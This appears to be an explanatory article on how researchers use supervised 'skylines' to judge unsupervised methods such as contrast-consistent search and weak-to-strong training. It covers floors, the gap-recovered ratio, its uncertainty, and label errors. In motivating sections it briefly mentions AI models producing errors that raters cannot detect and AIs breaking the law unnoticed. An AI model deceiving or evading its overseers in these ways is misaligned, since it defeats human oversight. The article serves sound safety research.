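# Supervised Upper Bounds for Unsupervised Methods in AI Safety Research

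## What a supervised upper bound is

A supervised upper bound is the score a machine learning system reaches when trained on correct answers. Researchers compare it with the scores of methods that have to work without those answers. The comparison matters in AI safety because several methods there target tasks for which nobody can supply correct answers, and such a method's score means little without knowing how high a score was possible.

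### Labels, prompts and probes

Suppose a language model has answered a few thousand yes-or-no questions and we want to know which of its answers are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?" A label is the verdict on one answer, here "true" or "false". Supervised training uses labels, and unsupervised training does not. Gold labels are the ones an experiment treats as correct, but they can still contain errors, for instance when another model helps produce them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), the gold labels for a set of maths solutions came partly from asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the intermediate steps.

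The simplest way to get a verdict on an answer is to ask the model for one. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no worked examples. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) end such a prompt with a question like "Is this claim true?" and use the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word as a truth score. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples before the question, each with its verdict. If those verdicts are gold labels, the prompt is already a mild form of supervision. Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model's weights by training it on examples of the task.

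A probe leaves the model as it is. While a neural network processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, and a probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property off them. Most probes are linear. For activations φ(x) on a text x, the probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where θ holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the text is true. Supervised training picks θ and b so that p comes out high on statements labelled true and low on the rest. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier of this sort, after some preprocessing, on layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B. It sorted true from false statements in a test set with 94% accuracy.

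An unsupervised probe has the same form, but its θ is fitted without labels. Contrast-consistent search (Burns et al.) searches for a θ with which the probe classifies the two halves of a contrast pair oppositely. A contrast pair is the same question completed once with "Yes" and once with "No".

### Why anyone would do without labels

Training a model on human labels can teach it the wrong thing. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their mistakes, and that a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect.

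Wen and colleagues measured how inaccurate human labels can be on a task where models are much better than people. The task is to read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and say which one the man wrote. Five annotators got 60% right on the test examples and only 53.8% on the training examples, where chance is 50%. With gold labels, the model reached about 80%, though anyone relying on the annotators would have concluded that the task was nearly hopeless.

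Some tasks have no answer key either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its examples come from alignment research, such as judging what a model's results on an honesty test imply about a more advanced system. Hiring more annotators and taking a majority vote would help if their errors were random, but it helps much less when they all lean the same way.

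This is why researchers are interested in unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to apply what it already knows to a task without any external labels. But testing whether a label-free method works requires labels. Experimenters therefore choose a task whose answers they know, hide the labels from the method during training, and use them to grade it afterward. As a result, they test the method only where it is least needed. Canavan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a method for catching AIs that break the law in ways people would not notice, where a failure could go undetected until it became catastrophic. Good results on gradable tasks are evidence about ungradable ones only to the extent that the two are similar, and no upper bound removes that limitation.

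Researchers can also train another system on the hidden labels and see how much better it does than the unsupervised method.

### Skyline, floor and headroom

That other system is called the supervised oracle, and its score is called the skyline. (*Activation Oracles* (2025) uses "oracle" differently, for language models trained to describe another model's activations.) More broadly, a skyline is the score of any reference system that is given information that the tested method is not, usually correct labels. Many papers call this score a "ceiling".

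The floor is the score a method must beat to show anything, and the headroom is the distance from the floor to the skyline. Chance is the obvious floor, but it is often too low. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several studies in which probes trained on a network with randomised weights still recovered a good deal of information, so a probe that beats chance on a trained network has not necessarily found anything the network learned. Canavan and colleagues use several floors, including zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompts with randomly assigned labels, and a probe whose θ points in a random direction.

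In a hypothetical example, a label-free probe correctly classifies 72% of a set of answers as true or false. Half the answers are true, so guessing would score 50%.

- On one set, a probe trained with gold labels on the same activations gets 74%. The headroom is 24 points and the label-free probe has covered 22 of them. A cleverer way of searching without labels could add perhaps two points. If 72% is too low to be of use, the thing to change is the model, the layer or the type of classifier.
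- On another set, the labelled probe gets 95%. Now the headroom is 45 points and the same 72% covers less than half of it. The activations support a far better classifier, and the label-free method missed it.

Papers often report this share of the headroom as a single number, the gap recovered, which depends on the floor as well as the skyline. If simply asking the model already gives 71%, the label-free probe's 72% is an improvement of only one point on either set.

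The term "upper bound" is slightly loose. A supervised oracle is one classifier trained on a limited number of labels, so another method could score higher. Researchers need to check in each case whether the oracle's score is above anything the tested method could reach.

### Present in the model, or found by the method

The source of the problem differs between the two sets in the example, and we can't identify it from the label-free score alone. A skyline helps us judge separately whether the information is present in the model and whether the method found it.

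Burns and colleagues more or less define activations as containing useful information about the answers if someone with the correct labels could train a small probe on those activations to high accuracy. It makes sense to attribute a low score to a label-free method only if this condition holds. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) also begins with a supervised check. It first builds a dictionary of features with supervision, to verify that the properties of interest fit the model's internal states, and then uses that dictionary as the ideal against which to judge sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into features without labels.

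Neither a high skyline nor a low one settles whether the model represents the property. When the skyline is high, the probe may have learned the property from the labels. A probe with enough capacity can memorise its training examples, in which case its accuracy reveals little about the model. Belinkov describes how Hewitt and Liang check for this. They train the same probe on randomised labels, which it can fit only by memorising, and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. They call the difference selectivity, and it tended to be high for linear probes and low for non-linear ones. The check suits properties of single words, but it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, such as truth.

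When the skyline is low, the information may be missing, or the probe may have been too simple to extract it. This is one reason Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the most complex probe available to estimate how much information a model holds. The risk that a complex probe will memorise is a reason to prefer a simpler one, and the dispute has no general answer. The fairest comparison for a label-free probe is probably a supervised probe of the same form on the same activations, since the use of labels is then the only difference. A more powerful oracle can be used to estimate how well any method could do on the task.

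Even a well-measured supervised upper bound doesn't show whether the model uses the information. A probe might predict whether a statement is true from activations that don't affect what the model goes on to write. Belinkov regards this gap between correlation and use as a main limitation of probing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* about what one can conclude from the presence of information in a network alone.

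### From word senses to the "ceiling" row

Researchers were putting upper and lower bounds on scores before neural language models existed. Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, estimated both bounds for programs that decide which meaning a word has in a passage, such as whether a "crane" is a bird or a machine. They noted that part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, already had generally accepted bounds of about 90% and 95%. Word-sense disambiguation had none, so nobody could say whether the 70 to 72% that published systems scored on the word "interest" was good.

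For the lower bound, Gale and colleagues imagined a program that ignores the passage and always picks the word's most frequent sense in the test set. It averaged 75% on thirty ambiguous words from a random sample. For the word "issue", the lower bound was 96%, so one of their own programs did worse than this baseline despite scoring 94%.

Gale and colleagues used the rate at which human judges agree with one another as their upper bound, reasoning that nobody can measure a program more finely than that. In an earlier experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people had sorted sentences by the sense of a word and agreed only 68% of the time, which put the upper bound below the lower one. Gale and colleagues wrote that such a task lacks "dynamic range", an older name for headroom, and switched to the easier task of judging whether two passages use a word in the same sense. Agreement on that task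 was 96.8%.

Human agreement has since turned out to be a poor upper bound. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators and trained a simple classifier on their labels. The classifier agreed with the annotators better than they agreed with each other, with an F1 score of 0.67 against 0.58. F1 combines the share of a system's positive labels that are right with the share of true positives it finds. The classifier scored higher because it always picks the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes pick the less likely one by chance. This result depends on the classifier fitting the task reasonably well. Still, for work on tasks beyond human ability, a system trained on gold labels makes more sense as an upper bound than human agreement does.

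*A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction* (Klein and Manning, 2002) made that kind of comparison two decades earlier. Its program learned to split sentences into phrases without seeing any correct analyses. It had an F1 of 71, compared with 30 for random trees and 82 for a parser trained on correct analyses. An older type of grammar scored 48.2 without labels and only 53.5 with them, which is worse than the 60.0 from branching every sentence to the right. Better unsupervised learning would probably not have helped that grammar much, because it described English too poorly to score well even with correct labels.

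They also reported a separate upper bound of 87. Their program could only split phrases in two, while the reference analyses often split them into more parts, so no program with the same restriction could score above 87. The supervised parser scored 82 with the restriction and 88.9 without it. The second score could exceed 87 because the bound applies only to parsers with the restriction.

Dan Klein later co-wrote the 2022 paper with Burns. Its results table has a row called "LR (Ceiling)" for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained on labelled activations. The year before, Belinkov had used "skyline" for reference points as different as human performance, the best published result and a dedicated model trained on the task from scratch. By 2026 the convention had become specific enough that Canavan and colleagues gave each family of methods its own ceiling, with gold-labelled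 few-shot prompts for the prompting methods and a supervised probe for the probes.

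## How the gap to the upper bound is measured

The number in a "ceiling" row depends on how the researchers trained their supervised oracle, and another reasonable training recipe can change it by ten points. The measured gap between a label-free method and the ceiling therefore depends on that recipe, as well as on the size of the test set and the accuracy of the test labels.

### What fixes a skyline

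In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained two oracles with gold labels on the same set of language tasks. A linear probe on the model's final activations averaged 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model averaged 82%.

Suppose a label-free method scores 70% on these tasks and the floor is 60%. The method has closed 83% of the gap between the floor and the probe's score, but only 45% of the gap between the floor and the fine-tuned model's score. Both figures are correct because the two upper bounds measure different things. The probe's score estimates how well a linear classifier could read the answers from the model's existing activations, while the fine-tuned model's score estimates how well the model could do if training could also change those activations.

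Several choices go into a skyline, and a paper should state all of them:

- How many labels the oracle gets. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) gave a supervised parser 55 labelled sentences and it reached an F1 of 55.5. With 1,700 it reached 81.2.
- Which distribution the labels come from. The oracle may learn from the same dataset that supplies the test questions, or from a related one.
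- Which features the oracle sees. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on a weaker model's labels and then fitted a gold-label probe to the new activations, the probe's average rose from 72% to 78%.
- How large its function class is, meaning the range of rules it could learn. A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary through the activations.
- Whether it is a probe, a few-shot prompt or a fully fine-tuned model. For most model sizes that Burns and colleagues tried, a prompt with five gold examples did poorly. For the largest models it was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks.

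Researchers also have to remeasure the skyline when they change the method. One task in the 2023 paper was reward modelling, which means training a model to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues added a training step in which the model learned to continue the dialogues without seeing any preferences. This step would also help a model trained on gold labels, so they added it to the oracle's training too. The method still recovered about 10 to 20% more of the gap than before. If they had kept the old oracle, some of the apparent progress would have come from giving the extra training only to the method.

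Even with all of these choices fixed, a trained oracle usually falls somewhat short of the best possible classifier of its own type, because it learned from a limited number of labels. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, calculate the shortfall for a simplified case, linear regression on a pretrained model's features. If the features vary in d directions and the oracle trains on L labels with random noise of variance σ², the noise adds σ²d/L to its expected error. More labels reduce this part of the error, but not the part that arises because the features can't express the right answer exactly.

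A measured skyline tends to underestimate the best achievable score, which makes label-free methods look closer to the limit than they are. Sometimes the oracle scores too low for the comparison to be meaningful. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), a small model beat a larger model's "strong ceiling" on two of four tasks for one pairing of models. The results table has dashes for those tasks because there was no gap to recover.

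### The gap recovered

The standard way of reporting the distance comes from the 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues. They wanted to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. They fine-tuned the small model on gold labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those imperfect labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on gold labels. If the small model scores f, the large model trained on its labels scores m, and the large model trained on gold labels scores c, then the gap recovered is

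G = (m − f) / (c − f).

Burns and colleagues call this "performance gap recovered", or PGR. It is 0 if the large model does as well as its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would with gold labels. It is negative if the large model does worse than its supervisor, and above 1 if it beats the skyline. The formula doesn't require a small supervisor, so it works for any method with a floor and a skyline.

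Plain fine-tuning recovered a median of about 25% of the gap across 22 language tasks when GPT-4 was the large model and the supervisor was roughly at the level of GPT-2. When Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the large model's confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the supervisor, the median rose to nearly 80%. On reward modelling, plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

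A ratio like this makes it easy to compare tasks with different amounts of headroom, but it leaves out the scores. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on labels from two supervisors. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the skyline was 93.4% in both cases.

- With GPT-2 as supervisor, the floor was 64.7% and plain fine-tuning reached 77.9%, a gap recovered of 46%.
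- With a 1.8-billion-parameter model as supervisor, the floor was 83.8% and plain fine-tuning reached 88.1%, a gap recovered of 45%.

These two results are about equally good by the ratio, but the model with the GPT-2 supervisor makes almost twice as many mistakes, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to use it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the same confidence term that had worked well for Burns and colleagues left the large model at 62.2%, below its GPT-2 supervisor's 64.9%, so the gap recovered was −11%.

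*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses test accuracy in the main text and reports the ratio only in an appendix, commenting that its variation across supervisors offers no meaningful insight. There is little reason to choose between the two measures, since anyone who has f, m and c can compute G, but none of them can be recovered from G alone.

### How uncertain the ratio is

Each of the three scores comes from a finite test set and has a standard error. To see how these errors carry over to G, change one score slightly and hold the other two fixed. A small change in m changes G by 1/(c − f) times as much. For the skyline, the factor is −G/(c − f), and for the floor it is −(1 − G)/(c − f). If the errors are independent, with standard errors s_m, s_c and s_f, squaring each contribution and adding them up gives

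Var(G) ≈ [s_m² + G² s_c² + (1 − G)² s_f²] / (c − f)².

Most of the uncertainty in G comes from dividing by the gap between the floor and the skyline. For example, if the floor is 0.60, the method scores 0.70 and the skyline is 0.80, then G is 0.5. With a test set of 1,000 questions, each of the three scores has a standard error of about 0.015. The bracketed term is then 1.5 × 0.015², and its square root is 0.018. Dividing that by the gap of 0.20 gives a standard error for G of about 0.09. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.32 to 0.68, which is wide but informative.

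If the floor stays at 0.60 but the skyline is 0.64 and the method scores 0.62, G is still 0.5 and the bracket is unchanged. The headroom is only 0.04, however, so the standard error of G is about 0.46 and the interval runs from −0.4 to 1.4. The data are consistent with the method recovering none of the headroom and with it passing the skyline. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing this one to 0.09 would take about 25 times as many questions.

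Even 0.46 is optimistic, because the formula treats G as a straight line near the measured values. That is reasonable only when the headroom is several times its own standard error. Here the standard error is about 0.021, so the headroom is less than two standard errors from zero, and a ratio whose denominator might be zero can take almost any value. On real data, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) reports a gap recovered of over 1,000% where the headroom was a quarter of a point.

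The assumption of independent errors is usually wrong as well, but this tends to make the error in G smaller. Researchers normally test the floor, the method and the oracle on the same questions, so if the sample contains many easy questions, all three scores go up together. The three factors above, 1/(c − f), −G/(c − f) and −(1 − G)/(c − f), add up to zero, so an error that shifts all three scores equally has no effect on G.

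How much this helps depends on how often the systems disagree. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the method is right and the floor wrong on 15%, and the reverse is true on 5%. The method then scores 10 points higher. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for this difference, while using the question-by-question results gives 1.4.

A paired bootstrap gives an interval for G without a formula. The evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random with replacement from the 1,000 test questions, keeps all three systems' results together for each question, and recomputes f, m, c and G. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the G values forms the interval. It can be asymmetric, which is appropriate for a ratio. If the skyline falls below the floor in a noticeable share of the draws, it is better to report the scores and omit the ratio.

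The bootstrap doesn't capture the randomness of training. A second training run with another random seed would give a somewhat different oracle and a somewhat different method. Many papers report only this variation between seeds. Le and colleagues give standard deviations over three seeds, none above 0.77 points. But one of their test sets has 915 examples, so at an accuracy of 76% the choice of test examples alone contributes a standard error of 1.4 points. Repeating the training doesn't reduce that error, because every run uses the same test set. Measuring both sources of variation would require several training runs and a bootstrap over the questions.

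### Wrong labels in the test set

So far the test labels have been correct. Suppose instead that each yes-or-no label has a probability e of being flipped, regardless of the question and of what the classifier does. A classifier with true accuracy a then agrees with the label in two situations. Either both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − e), or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)e. Its measured accuracy is

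a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a fraction e of the labels are flipped, a perfect classifier scores 1 − e. With 5% of the labels flipped, no classifier can reliably score above 95%, so an oracle that scores 95% may have no room left to improve. At the same error rate, a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% scores 77%, and one that guesses still scores 50%.

Random flips do less harm to the gap recovered than to the scores. The expression above equals a(1 − 2e) + e, so flips shrink every difference between two scores by the same factor, 1 − 2e, which cancels in the ratio. They still make G less precise. A flip rate of 10% shrinks the headroom by a fifth and increases the standard error of G by about a quarter.

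Label errors that follow a pattern are worse, because an oracle can learn the pattern. Suppose 5% of the labels in both the training and test data are wrong in a consistent way. An oracle that reproduces the errors scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 95%. A label-free method that gets every question right scores 95%. With a floor of 50%, its gap recovered is 0.9, so it looks slightly worse than the oracle even though it is more accurate.

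It is hard to know how often this happens, because detecting it requires better labels than the experiment has. Shi and colleagues suggest it may happen in parsing, where the gold analyses follow conventions that a parser cannot discover from raw text, so an unsupervised parser may lose points for reasonable analyses. They suggest testing parsers by how useful their analyses are for another task, such as machine translation. Preference data probably has the same problem. The datasets that Le and colleagues use include one labeled by people choosing between two replies and another labeled from GPT-4's ratings, so a model that has learned the standards of one can fail on the other.

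### When the test data come from another source

Le and colleagues studied that situation in experiments published in May 2026. They trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. As in the 2023 paper, a small model learned from gold labels and then labelled examples for a larger one. With two model families, there were 24 combinations in which the training and test datasets differed.

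A model in this position can fall short of the skyline because its training data differ from the test data, or because its labels came from a weaker model. A single skyline can't separate these causes, so Le and colleagues use two. Let c_T be the score of the large model trained on gold labels from the test dataset, c_S the score of the same model trained on gold labels from the source dataset, and m_S the score of the large model trained on the small model's labels for the source dataset. All three face the same test questions. Then

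c_T − m_S = (c_T − c_S) + (c_S − m_S).

The term c_T − c_S measures how difficult the transfer is even with perfect supervision, and c_S − m_S measures how much performance is lost without gold labels.

Their best method, ANCHOR, penalises the large model when its activations drift far from their pretrained values. Its mean gap across the 24 combinations was 5.45 points, of which 5.22 came from the transfer and only 0.23 from weak supervision. The transfer term is the same for every method because it involves only models trained on gold labels. Weak supervision added 1.15 points to the gap for plain fine-tuning and 2.83 for SEAM, in which the large model writes rationales to help the small one label. A researcher who saw only ANCHOR's total of 5.45 might try to improve the labels, but this could reduce the gap by only about a quarter of a point on average.

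ANCHOR's average cost of weak supervision is only 0.23 points because gains and losses of several points mostly cancel out. Calculated from the accuracies that Le and colleagues publish for each combination, the cost ranges from −5.2 to +4.8 points. It is negative in 11 of the 24 cases, which means that the model trained on imperfect labels transferred better than the one trained on gold labels.

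On the test set of PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, models trained on the dataset's own gold labels did worse than models trained on gold labels from other datasets. In the Llama family, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%, and the one trained on the RAIL dataset scored 96.5%. The supposed upper bound is therefore too low in all four combinations that use this test set. Excluding these four raises the mean transfer gap from 5.22 points to 7.4 across the remaining 20. Le and colleagues used the same training settings everywhere, and these may have suited PKU-SafeRLHF badly, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine the cause.

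A skyline can also fail as an upper bound when the dataset stays the same. When the training and test data came from the same source, ANCHOR's mean gap to the model trained on gold labels was −0.11 points, and ANCHOR scored higher in 8 of 12 cases. That difference is far too small to show that weak labels are better than gold ones, so it makes more sense to call the two equal. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because ANCHOR includes the penalty on drifting activations, while the gold-label model had ordinary training. An oracle with the same penalty might well have scored higher, as the oracle of Burns and colleagues did once it received the method's extra training step.

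*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of shift, in which the large model trains on the new data but the supervisor was not trained on anything like it. A small image classifier, trained on ordinary photographs, labelled images corrupted in 19 ways, and a large model learned from those labels. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the large model did worse than its supervisor, so the gap recovered was negative. The floor was trained on gold labels for the old data and the skyline on gold labels for the new data, so the headroom between them combines the large model's greater ability with the benefit of training on the new data. Separating the two would require one more reference system, a large model trained on gold labels for the old data.

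### Labels spent on tuning

All of these comparisons assume that the researchers kept the gold labels away from the tested method. But a method trained without labels can still depend on them. Researchers have to choose its settings and decide when to stop training, and the easiest way is to try several options and keep whichever scores best on labelled examples, which could instead be used to train a supervised model.

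Shi and colleagues tested how much this matters for constituency parsing, the task Klein and Manning had worked on, in which a parser splits sentences into nested phrases. Many newer "unsupervised" parsers had been tuned on a development set of 1,700 labelled sentences. Shi and colleagues retuned four of them with 0, 15, 55 and 1,700 labelled sentences, and trained a supervised parser on the same sentences. The table gives the F1 scores.

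| Parser | 0 labels | 15 labels | 55 labels | 1,700 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN, tuned on the labels | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| DIORA, tuned on the labels | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Compound PCFG, tuned on the labels | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| ON-LSTM, tuned on the labels | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| Supervised parser | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Supervised parser with two additions | – | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

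ON-LSTM gains more than 12 points from 15 labelled sentences that it never trains on, which moves it from the lowest score of the four unsupervised parsers to the highest. A plain supervised parser outscores all four with 55 labelled sentences, and leads by 29 points with 1,700. Two additions improve the supervised parser without more labels. One creates new training sentences by swapping phrases between existing ones, and the other retrains the parser on its own output. With both, it outscores the unsupervised parsers using only 15 labelled sentences, five of which go to tuning.

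Shi and colleagues propose that researchers either tune without labels, for example by how well the model predicts text, or tune with as few labels as possible and compare the result with a supervised model trained on the same labels. The supervised model serves as a floor, since there is no practical reason to use a method that can't beat it. On tasks that nobody can label, nobody could find the settings that produce ON-LSTM's 51.5, so the relevant score would be 39.0.

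Weakly supervised learning, where the training labels come from low-effort sources such as keyword rules, went through a similar correction. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) re-examined five popular methods on eight datasets. All five beat the noisy labels they were trained on when clean labels were available for tuning, but barely did so when tuned on noisy labels alone. Training directly on the clean labels beat these methods in almost all cases, and 10 to 20 clean examples per class were enough for most of the classification tasks.

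Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the old benchmarks were too easy. They measured the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which ordinary supervised training catches up with the best use of the noisy ones. It was below 200 on four of six older datasets, which supports Zhu and colleagues, but above 1,000 on two harder datasets with 31 and 77 classes. The people who wrote the labelling rules for the harder datasets had first looked at 250 labelled examples, but the rules would still do better than supervised training if those examples were counted. The result of an equal-label comparison therefore depends on the task. A crossover point is more informative than a single comparison because it shows how many clean labels the method can replace.

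Gold labels can enter weak-to-strong experiments in less obvious ways. Burns and colleagues tested stopping training when accuracy on gold labels was highest, which they call cheating and don't count as a method. Compared with training to the end, this raised the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. They also disclose that they checked their methods against gold labels many times during development, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Lang and colleagues' method uses gold labels from another dataset to train a classifier that predicts which questions the large model can answer, while their plain fine-tuning baseline doesn't use these labels.

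The small supervisor also needs gold labels for its own training, so Dong and colleagues report a second measure alongside the gap recovered, called the outperforming ratio. They train the large model directly on the supervisor's gold labels and divide its error by the error of the large model that learned from the supervisor. A ratio below 1 means that training directly on the gold labels worked better. In their simulations, a large model whose features overlapped heavily with its supervisor's beat the supervisor, so the gap recovered was positive, but it did worse than the directly trained model. With little overlap, it could beat both if the supervisor labelled enough examples, but the directly trained model eventually overtook it as the number of gold labels grew.

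## Contrast-consistent search against a probe trained with labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels in training. Burns and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, also chose the learning rate without labels, by how reliably it lowered a label-free loss. They did use the test labels for one decision that later proved important, which was choosing which of the probe's two outputs means "true". On average across five language models, CCS recovered 24%, 40% or 63% of the gap to a probe trained with gold labels, depending on the floor from which the gap is measured.

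### How CCS works

CCS starts with a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer at the end. For example, if the question is whether the film review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative, both texts contain the review and the question, but x⁺ ends with the answer "positive" and x⁻ ends with "negative". The language model processes both texts, and CCS keeps the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) at the end of each one, normally from the model's last layer.

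The two sets of activations differ because the texts end with different words, and also because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the wording, Burns and colleagues subtract an average from each:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average of φ(x⁺) over all the questions in the dataset, and μ⁻ is the average of φ(x⁻). Subtracting μ⁺ removes whatever all the texts ending in "positive" have in common. The difference between true and false answers remains, as long as "positive" is the right answer for some reviews and the wrong answer for others.

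A linear probe then turns each normalized activation into a probability p that the text is true. CCS adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the texts is true. A probe that assigns 0.5 to every text meets this condition, but its confidence loss is 0.25. Assigning 0 to every text brings the confidence loss to zero but raises the consistency loss to 1. Both losses are close to zero only if the probe assigns a probability near 1 to one text and near 0 to the other. Burns and colleagues run this optimisation ten times from random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

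To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and predicts "positive" if the result is above 0.5. This happens exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻). Since both probabilities come from the same θ and b, the condition is equivalent to

θ · [φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)] > 0.

So a trained CCS probe is a linear classifier applied to the difference between the two activations, and the constant b has no effect on its answers.

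The losses don't determine which side of this classifier is "true". Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. The consistency loss stays the same, and so does the confidence loss wherever the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gets every question wrong can therefore have the same loss as one that gets every question right.

Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both readings and reported the higher accuracy. They also sketched a way to choose between the readings without labels. If CCS puts two statements in opposite groups, exactly one of them should be true, so the claim that both are true must be false. The probe then classifies this combined claim, and the group it lands in is the "false" group. They didn't test the idea, but Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr.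 Model*.

A few labels would also be enough to choose between the probe's two readings. If a probe sorts questions with 70% accuracy, a majority vote over 15 labelled questions picks the right reading 95% of the time. However, choosing the better reading on the test set can make a useless probe look good, as later experiments with random probes showed.

### What the labelled probe has besides labels

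Burns and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets (500 from the smallest), with equal numbers of each answer. The datasets cover tasks such as judging sentiment, picking the topic of a news article and choosing the right ending for a story. They trained CCS on 60% of the questions without the correct answers, and trained their supervised oracle, a logistic regression, on the same 60% with the correct answers. They tested both on the other 40%.

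The labels are not the only difference between them. Logistic regression received the two normalized activations of each pair as separate inputs, so it computes

θ₁ · φ̃(x⁺) + θ₂ · φ̃(x⁻) + c

and predicts "positive" if the sum is above zero. CCS is the special case in which θ₂ = −θ₁ and c = 0. The oracle can represent every classifier that CCS can, and others besides. For example, it can use information that both texts share, such as the subject of the question, to guess which answer is more likely. CCS can't do this, because anything the two activations share cancels out in the difference.

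Some of the gap between them may therefore come from this extra freedom. A logistic regression on the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), with no constant term, would have the same form as CCS and isolate the effect of the labels. The main results table does not include this regression.

The extra freedom could also lower the oracle's score. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, has 4,096 activations in each layer, so the oracle must fit 8,192 weights using 600 labelled questions. With so few labels, it probably falls short of the best linear classifier for those activations. Burns and colleagues call it "the ceiling of all possible methods" in one caption, which is too strong. The oracle's score is a reasonable estimate of how well a linear probe can do on one layer with a few hundred labels.

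### One result, three floors

The simplest floor is chance, at 50%. A more demanding one is zero-shot prompting, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Language models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues also calibrated the zero-shot predictions by moving the threshold until half of them fell on each side. The table gives accuracies averaged over datasets and prompts, and the gap recovered uses the calibrated zero-shot accuracy as its floor.

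| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Labelled probe | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% | −14% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% | 22% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 26% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% | 49% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% | 18% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% | undefined |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% | 24% |

CCS beats calibrated prompting by 4.0 points on average, and the labelled probe beats CCS by 12.5 points. Measured from chance, CCS recovers 63% of the gap to the labelled probe (21.2 of 33.7 points). It recovers 40% when measured from uncalibrated zero-shot prompting, which averages 62.8% accuracy, and 24% when measured from calibrated prompting.

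The calibrated floor is the most relevant floor to compare against when deciding whether to use CCS, because anyone who can run CCS can also ask the model and adjust the threshold. But the adjustment assumes that the two answers are equally common. This was true here because Burns and colleagues used the labels to balance the datasets. On a real task, the right proportion might be unknown.

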